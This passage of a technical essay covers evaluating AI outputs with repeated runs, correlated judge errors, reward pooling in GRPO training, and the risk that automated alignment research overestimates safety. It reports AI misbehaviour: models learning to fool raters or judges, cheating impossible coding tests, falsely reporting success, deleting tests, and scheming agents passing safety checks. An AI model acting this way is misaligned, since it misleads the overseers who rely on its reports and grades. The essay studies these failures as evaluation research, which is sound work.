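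Some of the drop is expected because sixteen answers give a model more chances to fail than one. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, all sixteen answers would be correct only 70% of the time. The actual rate is higher, at 92.4%, because its errors are concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Repeating a question therefore adds little information about this model beyond the first answer, and most of its drop comes from adding the other three questions in the family. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed all six times, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

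Failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family of similar questions, but different models often failed the same question. In a family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed one particular variant. It accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three questions together. Averaging over the family would have made the topic look moderately difficult, when three of the questions were easy and one was hard.

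Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it, so the scores reflect known weak spots and would probably be higher on everyday requests. The human comparison is also limited. People working alone without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a smaller share than the best models got right on the full test, but nobody measured how consistently people answer across repeats and variants. The strict measure is also less precise, with a 95% interval of ±5.8 points for Gemini 4 Neon, compared with ±1.5 points for its single answers.

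### Choosing the mean, the best or the worst

The mean is the right summary when someone uses one answer per question and all failures are about equally bad. For example, a developer who reviews every patch by hand cares about the share that is good. The mean is also good for comparing versions of a model, because averaging over repeated runs makes small differences detectable. With enough runs, though, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. If one model is right 60% of the time on every question and another 61%, a large enough sample will show that the second is better, although majority voting would bring both close to 100%.

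The best of K is appropriate when a reliable check can identify a successful attempt, as with formal proofs or code that has thorough tests. Wang gives an example where it reverses the ranking by mean score. Model A has a 10% chance of solving each question, while model B always solves one half of the questions and never solves the other half. B has the higher mean, 50% against 10%. With a perfect checker, A overtakes B at seven attempts per question and approaches 100% with more. Without one, nobody can tell which of A's attempts is correct, so its best of K has no practical value.

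The gap between the mean and the best of K can also show what training changed. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on five kinds of business tasks. Training raised the average success rate by 4 to 15 points, depending on the kind. But when each version had 20 attempts per task, the two solved almost the same share of tasks at least once. Training seems to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally, without enabling it to solve many new ones.

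For an agent that handles the same task every day without supervision, the worst of K runs matters more. An agent that processes an invoice correctly 95% of the time will get through 20 invoices without an error only 36% of the time, if its errors are independent. K should match the number of successes in a row that the application needs, since pass^4 and pass^20 can rank two models differently. Pass^k also counts a misplaced comma and a deleted database as the same failure. A few runs will usually miss a rare failure, since one that occurs once in a hundred runs has a 94% chance of not appearing in six.

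## Errors that similar outputs share, and what training does with them

Repeated runs can't correct an error that every run contains. Whether a shared error harms training depends on which rollouts share it.

Suppose the wording of one bug report makes the judge score every patch for it two points too high. The group average also rises by two points, so no patch's advantage changes. In a benchmark, the same error would raise the model's score, but it would cancel in a comparison between two models if the judge made it for both.

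The cancellation fails if the shared error would push some grades past the end of the scale. Suppose four patches deserve grades of 7, 8, 9 and 10 on a scale that stops at 10. Adding two points to each gives 9, 10, 10 and 10. The three better patches now have the same advantage, so the model can't learn which of them is best.

### When the judge overrates one cluster

In the earlier group of sixteen patches, a judge that overrated the eight near-identical ones by two points gave them an average advantage of +1, although the other repair was just as good. Training then makes the overrated repair more likely.

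Pooling makes this mistake more consistent. Each grade also contains output-specific error and scoring noise, with a combined variance of 3.5 as before. If these errors are normally distributed, an overrated patch that keeps its own grade has about a 29% chance of getting a negative advantage. If every patch gets its cluster's average grade instead, that chance falls below 2%.

If GRPO only subtracts the group average, pooling leaves the total push towards the overrated repair unchanged. If GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, pooling roughly doubles the push. Without pooling, random errors raise the standard deviation of the grades to about 2.1 points, so the average advantage of the overrated patches is only about 0.5. With pooling, the sixteen rewards take two values, equally far from the group average, and each overrated patch gets an advantage of exactly 1. The same doubling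 would occur if the repair really were two points better, because pooling here makes training respond more strongly to any difference between clusters, whether it comes from quality or from the judge.

### Random errors with four different structures

Plesner and colleagues' experiment with inverted test results shows how much the structure of the errors matters. Each Python problem had three tests, and the model wrote sixteen programs per problem. The results for each problem formed a grid with one row per program and one column per test, and a program's reward was the share of tests it passed. They inverted 10% of the results in four patterns: whole grids, whole columns, whole rows or single cells. The table gives each model's best score during training, averaged over runs, with the number of runs in brackets.

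| What they inverted | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 (4) | 0.905 (3) |
| All results for a problem | 0.891 (6) | 0.900 (3) |
| One test's results, for all sixteen programs | 0.893 (2) | 0.891 (1) |
| All results of one program | 0.864 (2) | 0.866 (1) |
| Single results | 0.854 (2) | 0.875 (1) |

Before training, the models scored 0.487 and 0.609. Errors common to all sixteen programs lowered scores by at most 1.4 points out of 100, while errors in single programs or single results lowered them by 3.0 to 4.6. The evidence is thin, because most settings had only one or two runs and the validation set had only 90 problems. But the gap between the two upper patterns and the two lower ones appears in both models.

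Inverting one test's results for every program is often harmless because it shifts every reward by the same amount. Suppose five of the eight patches pass all three tests and the other three fail only the third test. Inverting the first test's results lowers all eight rewards by 1/3, so the advantages stay the same. But inverting the third test's results gives the five good patches 2/3 and the three bad ones 1, which reverses the ranking.

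Inverting the whole grid always reverses the ranking, and a short derivation shows why training can survive it. Each reward r becomes 1 - r, and the group average m becomes 1 - m. A program's distance from the average changes from r - m to m - r, while the standard deviation stays the same, so its advantage A becomes -A. If this happens to a fraction p of groups,

expected advantage = (1 - p)A + p(-A) = (1 - 2p)A

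The expected advantage keeps 80% of its size at p = 0.1, 40% at p = 0.3 and none at p = 0.5. The best scores for Qwen3 8B loosely followed this pattern, falling from 0.896 with 20% of groups inverted to 0.880 with 30%, 0.817 with 40% and 0.599 with 50%. The model still improved at 50% because a response without a code block got a penalty of -0.25, which Plesner and colleagues never inverted.

The formula also leaves out clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can change the probability of each word. In these runs the limits were 28% for increases and 20% for decreases, so reversing an advantage doesn't always reverse the update exactly.

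Some errors erase the signal instead of reversing it. If a verifier fails every program in a group, right or wrong, all the advantages are zero and the group has no effect on training. In a single run, the verifier failed every program in half of the groups and passed every program in another 5%, and the best score was 0.896. The error rate alone is therefore a poor measure of the damage.

These random errors don't simulate a persistent blind spot. Plesner and colleagues came closer to doing so when they replaced the tests with an AI verifier that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The smaller verifier's score was lower than the score with 40% of groups inverted. Each figure comes from one run.

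Both verifiers recognized more than 90% of the passing results, but the smaller one also accepted more failing ones. With the smaller verifier, the trained model's true score peaked at step 39 and then declined to 0.652, while the verifier's rewards kept rising. We would expect this pattern if the model learned to write programs that the verifier wrongly accepts, but the pattern doesn't prove it, because the rewards came from training problems and the true scores from validation problems.

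### How a quirk becomes a shared error

Training can turn an output-specific error into a shared one by changing what the model writes. Suppose one patch in eight contains the comment "correct code", which makes the judge add two points, and the patches are otherwise equally good. The commented patches get positive advantages, so the comment becomes more common. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the comment by 1.5, the error develops as follows.

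| Rounds of training | Patches with the comment | Average overrating, in points | Variance of this error among patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 52% | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 89% | 1.78 | 0.39 |
| 15 | 98% | 1.97 | 0.06 |

At the start, the average grade over many patches is a quarter of a point too high. After fifteen rounds it is almost two points too high, and the comment hardly adds to the spread of the grades any more. A developer who watched only the grades would see them rise by 1.7 points and vary less, and might take both as signs of progress. Nearly all patches now have the comment, so it no longer gives any of them an advantage, but the rewards do not train the model to drop it.

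Pooling can slow the drift if it starts while the comment is still rare. Putting all eight patches in one cluster gives them the same reward, so a commented patch gains nothing over the others. But the cluster's average reward still rises with the share of commented patches in it. If the same rollout group contains another repair, training favors the repair that comes with the comment more often, because its average is higher.

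Human ratings can cause the same drift. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written dialogue, describes it as adverse selection. Training discourages the misleading outputs that raters notice and reinforces those they miss, so the ones that remain become harder to notice over time. Collecting the ratings in advance and training a reward model on them doesn't solve this, because the model in training can exploit the reward model's errors instead. In a well-known case from 2017, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to position itself between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the raters.

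In that case the raters erred because they saw only one camera view. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically, assuming that raters see only part of what a model does and rely on their beliefs about the rest. It proves that, under certain conditions, training on such ratings is guaranteed to produce a model that makes its performance look better than it is, goes to unnecessary lengths to make a good impression, or both. For example, if a reviewer sees only the program's log, a patch that suppresses error messages will look better than one that reports them.

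The KL penalty limits drift, but it limits common quirks much less than rare ones. If the original model does something with probability q and the trained model always does it, with everything else unchanged, the KL divergence is log(1/q). This is 2.1 for a comment that one patch in eight already contains, and 20.7 for a trick that the original model would use once in a billion attempts.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues varied the strength of this penalty while training a model to summarize texts. As they weakened it, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell. The most heavily optimized summaries contained triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

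### Whether training averages out bad labels

An older experiment with images suggests that networks can learn even when most of their training labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits. For each correctly labelled image, they added 100 with random labels. A random label is correct one time in ten, so among 101 labels for a given digit, about eleven are correct and each wrong digit appears about ten times. With that lead of eleven to ten, a network classified more than 90% of new images correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, another network reached 85% with ten random labels for each correct one.

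The network in effect takes a majority vote. Random labels push its parameters in directions that roughly cancel, leaving the effect of the small surplus of correct labels. The network was pooling labels over similar images, since results were nearly identical whether the random labels belonged to repeated copies of the correctly labelled images or to new images. It needed a lot of data to reach 90% accuracy, about 2,000 correct labels with ten random labels for each and about 10,000 with fifty.

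Rolnick and colleagues assumed that no adversary chose the errors. The errors could depend on the digit but not on the particular image, and the correct label was always the most common one. In a further test, they made particular digits more likely to appear as wrong labels. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one, and fell to about 50% when the two were equally frequent. If the wrong label had been more common, a network that learned its labels well would have given the wrong answer, as a vote does when most voters choose the same wrong answer.

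Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that human ratings contain a more dangerous kind of error. In item 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, he writes that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". Predicting their ratings as accurately as possible therefore requires predicting their mistakes too. A system that learned the ratings perfectly and then maximized them would seek out cases that raters mistakenly rate highly, which Yudkowsky expects to be fatal.

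The image experiment counts against a strong version of this claim. Mislabeling many images in the same way is a regular, easily described error, yet it did little harm as long as the correct label was more common. But the network still learns the error. If 20% of the images of a 1 are labeled 7, a network trained to predict labels will learn to give 7 a probability of about 20% when shown a 1. Accuracy doesn't reflect this because it counts only the most probable label, which is still 1.

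Training acts on the average reward, so an error made by only a minority of raters can still affect what the model learns. Suppose one rater in five adds five points to any patch with a confident comment, and the other four ignore the comment. A majority vote would be correct, but the average reward for a patch with such a comment would be one point too high, so the model would learn to write confident comments.

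In 2023, OpenAI trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, a case between random labels and a fully predictable rater. Larger strong models copied fewer of the weak models' mistakes, but strong models copied many more when the mistakes were easy to predict. Both sides have cited these experiments. The finding about predictable mistakes supports Yudkowsky's concern, though it doesn't show that the outcome would be fatal.

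The harm from errors also depends on where they occur. One participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* argues that a reward that is approximately correct everywhere is harmless, and that the danger comes from regions where it is far off. For example, if a judge is never wrong by more than one point, the patch it grades highest is at most two points worse than the best one. Suppose another judge grades 999 patches perfectly but gives a 10 to the one patch that disables the test and deserves a 0. Its average error is a hundredth of a point, but the patch it grades highest may be the worst one.

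The other participant doubts that the reward must be so accurate everywhere, and suggests that a very large number of examples might identify what people value closely enough. The first participant replies that a model may have an accurate concept of happiness without acting to promote it, and that strong training on ratings would probably lead the model to pursue high ratings rather than what the ratings were meant to measure.

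Each argument is sound under its own assumptions. Random errors average out if they are unrelated to the particular output and the correct label remains the most common, as was true of the errors that Plesner and colleagues inserted. Yudkowsky assumes that a model can learn to predict the errors and that optimization is strong enough to find the outputs where they are large. Present training is much weaker than perfect maximization, and developers can stop it when a separate test shows quality falling. The robot hand and the summaries show that even moderate optimization can find a rater's errors, but they don't show that the consequences must be catastrophic.

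### When research results share an error

Evidence from several studies can share an error, just as grades from several judges can. In May 2026, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute based an argument about AI safety on this. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan to have AI agents do more and more alignment research, which is research on getting AI systems to act as people intend. Each generation of agents would help to show that the next is safe.

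The research would lead to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be badly overconfident even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming.

They first claim that people can't reliably check some of the necessary work. Researchers can't safely release a dangerous system to see whether it causes harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge what the results imply about real use. Bowkis and colleagues hold that human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed. In physics, experiments eventually corrected mistaken beliefs, such as the 19th-century belief in an ether that carried light, but researchers have corrected mistakes less well in fields whose hypotheses are harder to test.

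Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about part of this work in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), because much alignment research consists of ordinary experiments and people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. An engineer who commented on *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, an online summary of the institute's paper, adds that one can measure how many of the relevant situations a set of tests covers. Neither reply removes the need to judge what a whole body of experiments implies, and the engineer says measuring coverage doesn't help with combining correlated evidence.

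Bowkis and colleagues also expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to find than errors in human research. Training on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, which is the drift described above. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it.

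Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports as evidence that current models make errors on hard tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. While people review the important results, they can also notice a recurring mistake and change the agents' instructions.

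Combining the papers can go wrong even if each one is sound within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how such agents behave. The papers may also share errors because the agents that wrote them have the same weights and training data, or because the reviewers have the same biases.

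An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the probability that an agent is scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers. An agent that isn't scheming always passes a paper's test. The theory behind the test has a 20% chance of being wrong. A scheming agent passes half the time if the theory is right and always if it is wrong, so it passes any one test with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. Now suppose the agent passes all ten tests.

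If each paper rests on a different theory, and the theories fail independently, a scheming agent would pass all ten with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. The probability of scheming then falls to 0.006/(1 + 0.006), about 0.6%. If all ten rest on the same theory, a scheming agent would pass them all with probability 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.2, or about 0.2, and the probability of scheming falls only to 0.2/1.2, about 17%. Each paper on its own is equally informative in both cases. A thousand more papers based on the shared theory would still leave the probability of scheming at about 17%.

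Real dependence may be harder to recognize. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. The formula for effective sample size would miss this because it uses only correlations between pairs. The dependence can also change suddenly. If a new agent could influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become wrong at the same time.

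Commenters on the summary compare this to how banks priced bundles of mortgages before 2008. The banks used a formula whose correlations came from years when house prices only rose. When prices fell, loans that had seemed nearly independent defaulted together.

Another commenter replies that readers will know AI-written research is unreliable and give it less weight. Millions of AI-written papers might then persuade people only as much as thousands of human ones, and the main problem would be weak evidence and slow progress, not overconfidence. That is plausible, but giving each paper less weight doesn't correct a shared error if readers still treat the papers as independent. They need to limit how much all the papers together can change their estimate. Suppose a cautious reader assumes that a scheming agent would pass each test with probability 0.8 instead of 0.6. After ten papers, the reader's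 probability of scheming is about 10%, already below the correct 17%. After a hundred, it is practically zero.

Bowkis and colleagues' remaining premise is that alignment research can't rely on trial and error, because an overconfident assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. They accept that researchers can still test their methods safely on current models, but warn that these methods may not work on systems more capable than people.

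Bowkis and colleagues make a theoretical argument and do not measure how strongly the errors in AI-written research are correlated. The study in which nine judges were worth about two independent ones makes a high correlation plausible, although those judges were labelling sentences and comparing responses, not doing research.

One possible remedy, used in safety engineering, is to draw a network of the assumptions behind each piece of evidence and calculate how doubt about one affects the rest. Bowkis and colleagues also consider basing the assessment on a few key papers, which makes the dependence simpler but requires trust in whoever selects them. In the example with ten papers, the most useful addition would be a study of the shared theory. If that study reduced the probability that the theory is wrong from 20% to 2%, the probability of scheming given the same ten papers would fall from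 17% to about 2%.

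## Telling a noisy copy from a real difference

Before pooling the eight patches, a developer needs grounds for treating their scores as measurements of one thing. This requires the assumption of exchangeability, which empirical Bayes also makes: nothing known about the patches gives a reason to expect one of them to be better than another. Formally, shuffling the scores among the outputs would leave their joint probability unchanged:

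p(x(1), ..., x(n)) = p(x(π(1)), ..., x(π(n))) for every reordering π

*The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications* (Bernardo, 1996) gives the example of a drug tested at several doses on men and women from several ethnic groups. One would hesitate to treat all the patients' responses as exchangeable, but doing so would often be reasonable within one combination of dose, sex and ethnic group.

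Outputs can be exchangeable and still differ in quality. In 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected to treating schools as exchangeable because records showed that they differed widely. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a blog post, replies that Kempthorne confused "exchangeable" with "identical", and that a model can include known differences as predictors. Exchangeability justifies moving all the scores towards the same average, and how far to move them depends on how much the outputs vary in quality.

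Exchangeable scores can still be dependent. The eight grades are exchangeable, but their errors have a correlation of 0.3 because the judge's shared error affects them all. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if a hidden quantity were drawn once and each score were then drawn independently from a distribution that depends on it. The average of many scores approaches a value set by that hidden quantity. For equally good patches, this value is their true quality plus the shared error, so the average can be wrong even though the scores are exchangeable.

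Whether outputs are exchangeable depends on what we know about them. A commenter on the blog post describes judging exchangeability as choosing which information to use. A clinical trial picked blindly from a database is exchangeable with all the others, but once we learn that it is a phase 2 trial, we should compare it with other phase 2 trials.

### Seven repairs and one deleted test

Suppose the bug report comes with a failing test. Seven of the eight patches fix the bug, and the eighth hides the failure by deleting the test. Each fix has a true value of 1 and the deletion has a true value of 0, so the average is 0.875. Before anyone reads the patches, each has a one-in-eight chance of being the bad one, so 0.875 is the correct expected value for every patch. Once the developer sees which patch deletes the test, the correct values are 0 for that patch and 1 for the others, but a pooled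 reward still gives all eight 0.875.

If each patch received its own correct reward, the good patches would each have an advantage of +0.125 and the bad one -0.875. Pooling makes all eight advantages zero, so training no longer discourages deleting tests. The result is worse if the rollout group also contains eight attempts at another repair, half of which fail. The group average is then 11/16, or about 0.69. The patch that deletes the test should have an advantage of -0.69, but pooling gives it +0.19, so training makes it more likely.

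The break-even condition favors pooling more strongly as the failure gets rarer, even though each deleted test does just as much harm. Giving the failure a more severe score doesn't solve this. If a deleted test scores -100, the average over the eight patches is -11.6, so pooling penalizes the seven honest patches too.

One alternative is to score a cluster by its worst member. This suits decisions about the whole cluster, such as whether to ship patches of this kind without review. It makes a poor training reward, because the seven good patches would also get 0. Noise also lowers the minimum score. With the error variance of 3.5 from the earlier example, the lowest of eight scores for equally good patches would average 2.7 points below their true quality. A low score is therefore a better reason to inspect a patch than to penalize the cluster.

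Inspection can also cover outputs that scored well. *OmniStepBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, uses fixed rules to select suspicious positive scores, and a second judge then reviews the agent's actions and the files it produced. This process reset to zero 143 positive scores that the evidence did not support, most often because the agent had been stuck in a loop. A rule that flags every patch with fewer tests than before would catch the deleted test even if the judge gave that patch a high grade. The developer could then pool only the patches that pass the rule.

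Medical statisticians have a method for handling groups that may not belong together, which they use when testing one drug on patients who share a genetic trait but have different diseases. As *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* explains, each disease group starts with a probability, often 0.5, of being exchangeable with the rest, and the results update it. The higher the updated probability, the more the model shrinks that group's estimate towards a common average instead of analysing the group alone.

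For the patches, suppose that the grades of ordinary group members are normally distributed around 6 with a variance of 3.5, and that an outsider is equally likely to get any grade from 0 to 10. A patch's chance of belonging to the group then rises from 0.5 to 0.68 if it is graded 6, and falls to 0.37 if it is graded 3 and to 0.01 if it is graded 0. A bad patch would keep its own score if the judge recognized it as bad, but would be pooled with the honest patches if the judge graded it 6.

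### Grading the same patch again

Grading one patch repeatedly isolates scoring noise, which accounts for 1.0 of the total variance of 3.5 in the running example. Regrading can't show whether the remaining 2.5 is output-specific error or real differences in quality because, as Kishore notes, the effects of a particular prompt or model stay the same from run to run. Anand collected three readings of everything because a single reading can't even separate noise from a judge's particular reaction to one system's answer to one question.

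To measure the judge's output-specific error, the developer can rename a patch's variables and remove its comments, confirm that the program still behaves the same, and have the judge grade the patch again. True quality hasn't changed, so any variation in the grades beyond the scoring noise is output-specific error. This method misses errors caused by anything the rewrites leave unchanged, such as the structure of the repair.

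### Comparing variation within and between outputs

If the judge grades every patch several times, the developer can calculate the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in single grades that lies between patches:

ICC = variance between patches / (variance between patches + variance within patches)

Within-patch variance is the variance among repeated grades of the same patch. Averaging n grades per patch raises the between-patch share of variance from ICC to n × ICC/(1 + (n - 1) × ICC). *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the ICC to measure how much of the variation between agent configurations is real rather than chance. When a judge supplies the scores, a high ICC shows only that the differences are repeatable, and the judge's quirks can also produce repeatable differences. The table shows four possible clusters whose single grades all have a variance of 3.5.

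| Cluster | Variance of repeated grades | ICC | Correct labels would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good patches, noisy judge | 3.5 | 0 | Equal quality |
| Equally good patches, judge with fixed quirks | 1.0 | 0.71 | Equal quality |
| Patches that really differ | 1.0 | 0.71 | Differences that match the grades |
| Equally good patches, fixed quirks, all overrated by two points | 1.0 | 0.71 | Equal quality, two points below the average grade |

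An ICC near zero supports pooling, since the judge can't reliably tell the patches apart. The patches may still differ in quality, because a judge that overlooks deleted tests would also produce an ICC near zero. An ICC of 0.71 has three possible explanations, which can only be distinguished with labels.

Combining grades from different tasks can also inflate the ICC. Suppose patches for an easy bug average 8 and patches for a hard one average 3, with no repeatable differences among patches for the same bug, so that the ICC within each bug is zero. If the developer combines the raw grades, the difference between the bugs adds a variance of 6.25, and the ICC rises to 6.25/(6.25 + 3.5), or 0.64. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* warns against combining tasks like this. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) deliberately measures the variance between tasks, so a high ICC there means that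 tasks differ in difficulty and that the agent is consistent on each.

An experiment in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* shows that a reliability figure may reveal little about the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded short science answers against checklists of ten yes-or-no items. KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently a test's items rank the test takers, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, although the judge got 4.7% of items wrong. In simulations with that error rate, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A cluster of near-identical patches can therefore produce a low reliability figure even when the judge is good.

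### Looking for a cause of the remaining differences

The next check is whether any feature of a patch, such as its length, its number of comments, or whether it edits a test file, predicts whether it scores above or below its cluster's average. If the patches were perfectly exchangeable, no feature would predict this. A reply under the exchangeability post points out that perfect exchangeability almost never holds in practice, so the useful question is how large the effect is.

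A feature that predicts the grades may reflect a quirk of the judge or a real difference between patches, and the statistics don't show which. If patches with more comments score higher, the judge may be biased toward comments, whereas lower scores for patches that edit test files probably reflect a difference that matters. The developer could subtract the effect of comments from the grades, but should keep the effect of edited tests and pool only the remaining variation.

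Eight patches are too few for this search. With twenty unrelated features and the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one appears to matter is 64%. The developer should look for effects across hundreds of clusters and confirm them on clusters not used in the search. Even then, a harmful edit that occurs only once will not produce a measurable pattern, which is another reason to use fixed rules for known dangers.

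### Splitting a cluster

A developer can also split a cluster in two and test whether the halves have different averages, but splitting by grade guarantees a difference. In the example, the four highest grades average 7.5 and the four lowest average 4.5, although all eight patches are equally good. Regrading with the same judge would still leave an expected gap of about 2.1 points, because most of the gap comes from quirks that the judge repeats.

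The split should therefore depend on something other than the grades, such as which function the patches change. Even then, the test can't detect small differences in small clusters. The difference between two groups of four has a standard error of 1.3 points, and each group would need 28 patches for a one-point difference to equal two standard errors. The test is also poor at finding one bad patch among many good ones, because that patch has little effect on its group's average unless the split happens to isolate it.

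### Checking a sample against trusted labels

The developer needs evidence from outside the judge to check whether its grades are correct. Suppose an experienced reviewer grades 50 patches, each for a different bug. The average gap between the judge's grades and the reviewer's would have a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the developer could easily detect a judge that is too generous by a full point on average.

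Rare failures are much harder to find by random sampling. If one patch in a thousand deletes a test, a random sample of 50 has a 5% chance of including one, and a 95% chance requires a sample of about 3,000. The reviewer's time is better split between a random sample and patches that rules have flagged.

Labels can also show where the judge makes mistakes. In the checklist experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the items that an answer did not contain but rejected only 0.1% of the items it did contain. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so it would make sense to rewrite those five first.

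Trusted labels contain errors too. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that random errors in the labels are indistinguishable from an error that all the judges share. If a label is a point too low, every judge appears to score that output a point too high. In the running example, label errors with a variance of 1.0 would raise the apparent variance of the shared error from 1.5 to 2.5.

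A second set of labels can correct this if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. The developer measures the judges' errors against each set and calculates the covariance between the two results, in which the label errors cancel on average. The method works best when the two sets come from different sources, such as a program that checks answers exactly and a separate AI judge.

### Why agreement cannot reveal a fully shared error

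If five judges all give a patch an 8, the patch may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and every judge is three points too generous. The grades, and any statistic calculated from them, are the same in both cases. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves the general case. Adding any amount to an output's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves every score unchanged, so shared error can't be identified from the judges' scores without outside evidence or further assumptions.

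Judges can agree more closely while their average grade becomes less accurate. Suppose five judges each have an error variance of 5. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, the expected variance among the five grades is 3.6, and the error variance of their average is 1.4. If the correlation is 0.8, the expected variance among the grades falls to 0.8, but the error variance of the average rises to 4.2.

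The same limit applies to repeated answers from one model. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and fifteen random samples all have the same meaning as that answer. They tested Qwen and Llama models of nine sizes on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more.

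Semantic entropy misses self-consistent errors. The researchers also tested a probe, a small network trained on labelled answers to recognize errors from the model's hidden states. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, the probe rated a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one 92% of the time when the errors varied, but only 79% when they were self-consistent.

Giving the same answers to a second model and also using its hidden states raised the 79% to 87%. Tan and colleagues attribute this gain to different models rarely sharing self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made one, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This is compatible with the earlier finding that two models often choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, because the larger Llama model may have answered many of these questions correctly. Part of the gain probably came from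 using a better model. In a test with answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, probes on models about ten times larger got 85% to 100% of the weight.

Disagreement between runs is still useful for deciding which answers to check. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering*, Saluru (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 1,001 questions about video clips three times each. Claude Opus 4.8 then answered the 207 questions on which the runs disagreed. Accuracy rose from 67.0% for the best single Gemini run to 68.4%. About 316 answers were still wrong, so on at least 109 questions all three Gemini runs must have agreed on a wrong answer, and the method never sends such questions to the second model.

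### Finding shared errors through contradictions

Some shared errors do leave a trace, because a model may contradict itself. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this in a study from November 2026. They tested 15 models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters on whether claims were true, and measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r,

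false agreement = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 - p₁)p₂(1 - p₂))

If two models err on 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on 0.5% of the claims. A correlation of 0.28 between their errors raises this to 2.3%, almost half of the better model's errors.

Calculating false agreement requires labels, but pairs of opposite claims give a minimum without them. A model that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both claims share an error. Suppose both models accept the false claim in ten of 100 pairs, and in six of those ten they also accept the true one. Those six contradictions are detectable without labels, so false agreement is at least 6%. In the other four pairs, both models accept only the false claim, which without labels looks the same as accepting only the true one.

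A developer could apply this to patches by asking two judges, in separate calls, whether a patch fixes the bug and whether it leaves the bug in place. The method needs a pair of questions for which exactly one correct answer is yes. Asking whether the patch is correct and whether it is readable wouldn't work, because both answers could be yes.

The models were biased towards answering yes, which makes contradictions more frequent. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this bias, contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the false agreement, depending on the dataset. On three of the four datasets with suitable pairs, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% of those accepted claims false.

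Probes on the models' hidden states reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer should measure how often two judges share errors instead of relying on judges from different families.

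Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find false claims among those that both models accepted. It ranked a false claim as more suspect than a true one 82% of the time on the dataset it was trained on, but only 64% on new datasets. It did worse than chance in 67 of 428 transfers. The detector worked as well with hidden states from one model as with those from both, and probes trained simply to tell true claims from false ones reached 90%. As in Tan and colleagues' tests, a more accurate reader seems to matter more than combining two models. The claims came from fixed datasets, but errors may overlap more when one model judges text another model wrote.

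### When raters disagree for a reason

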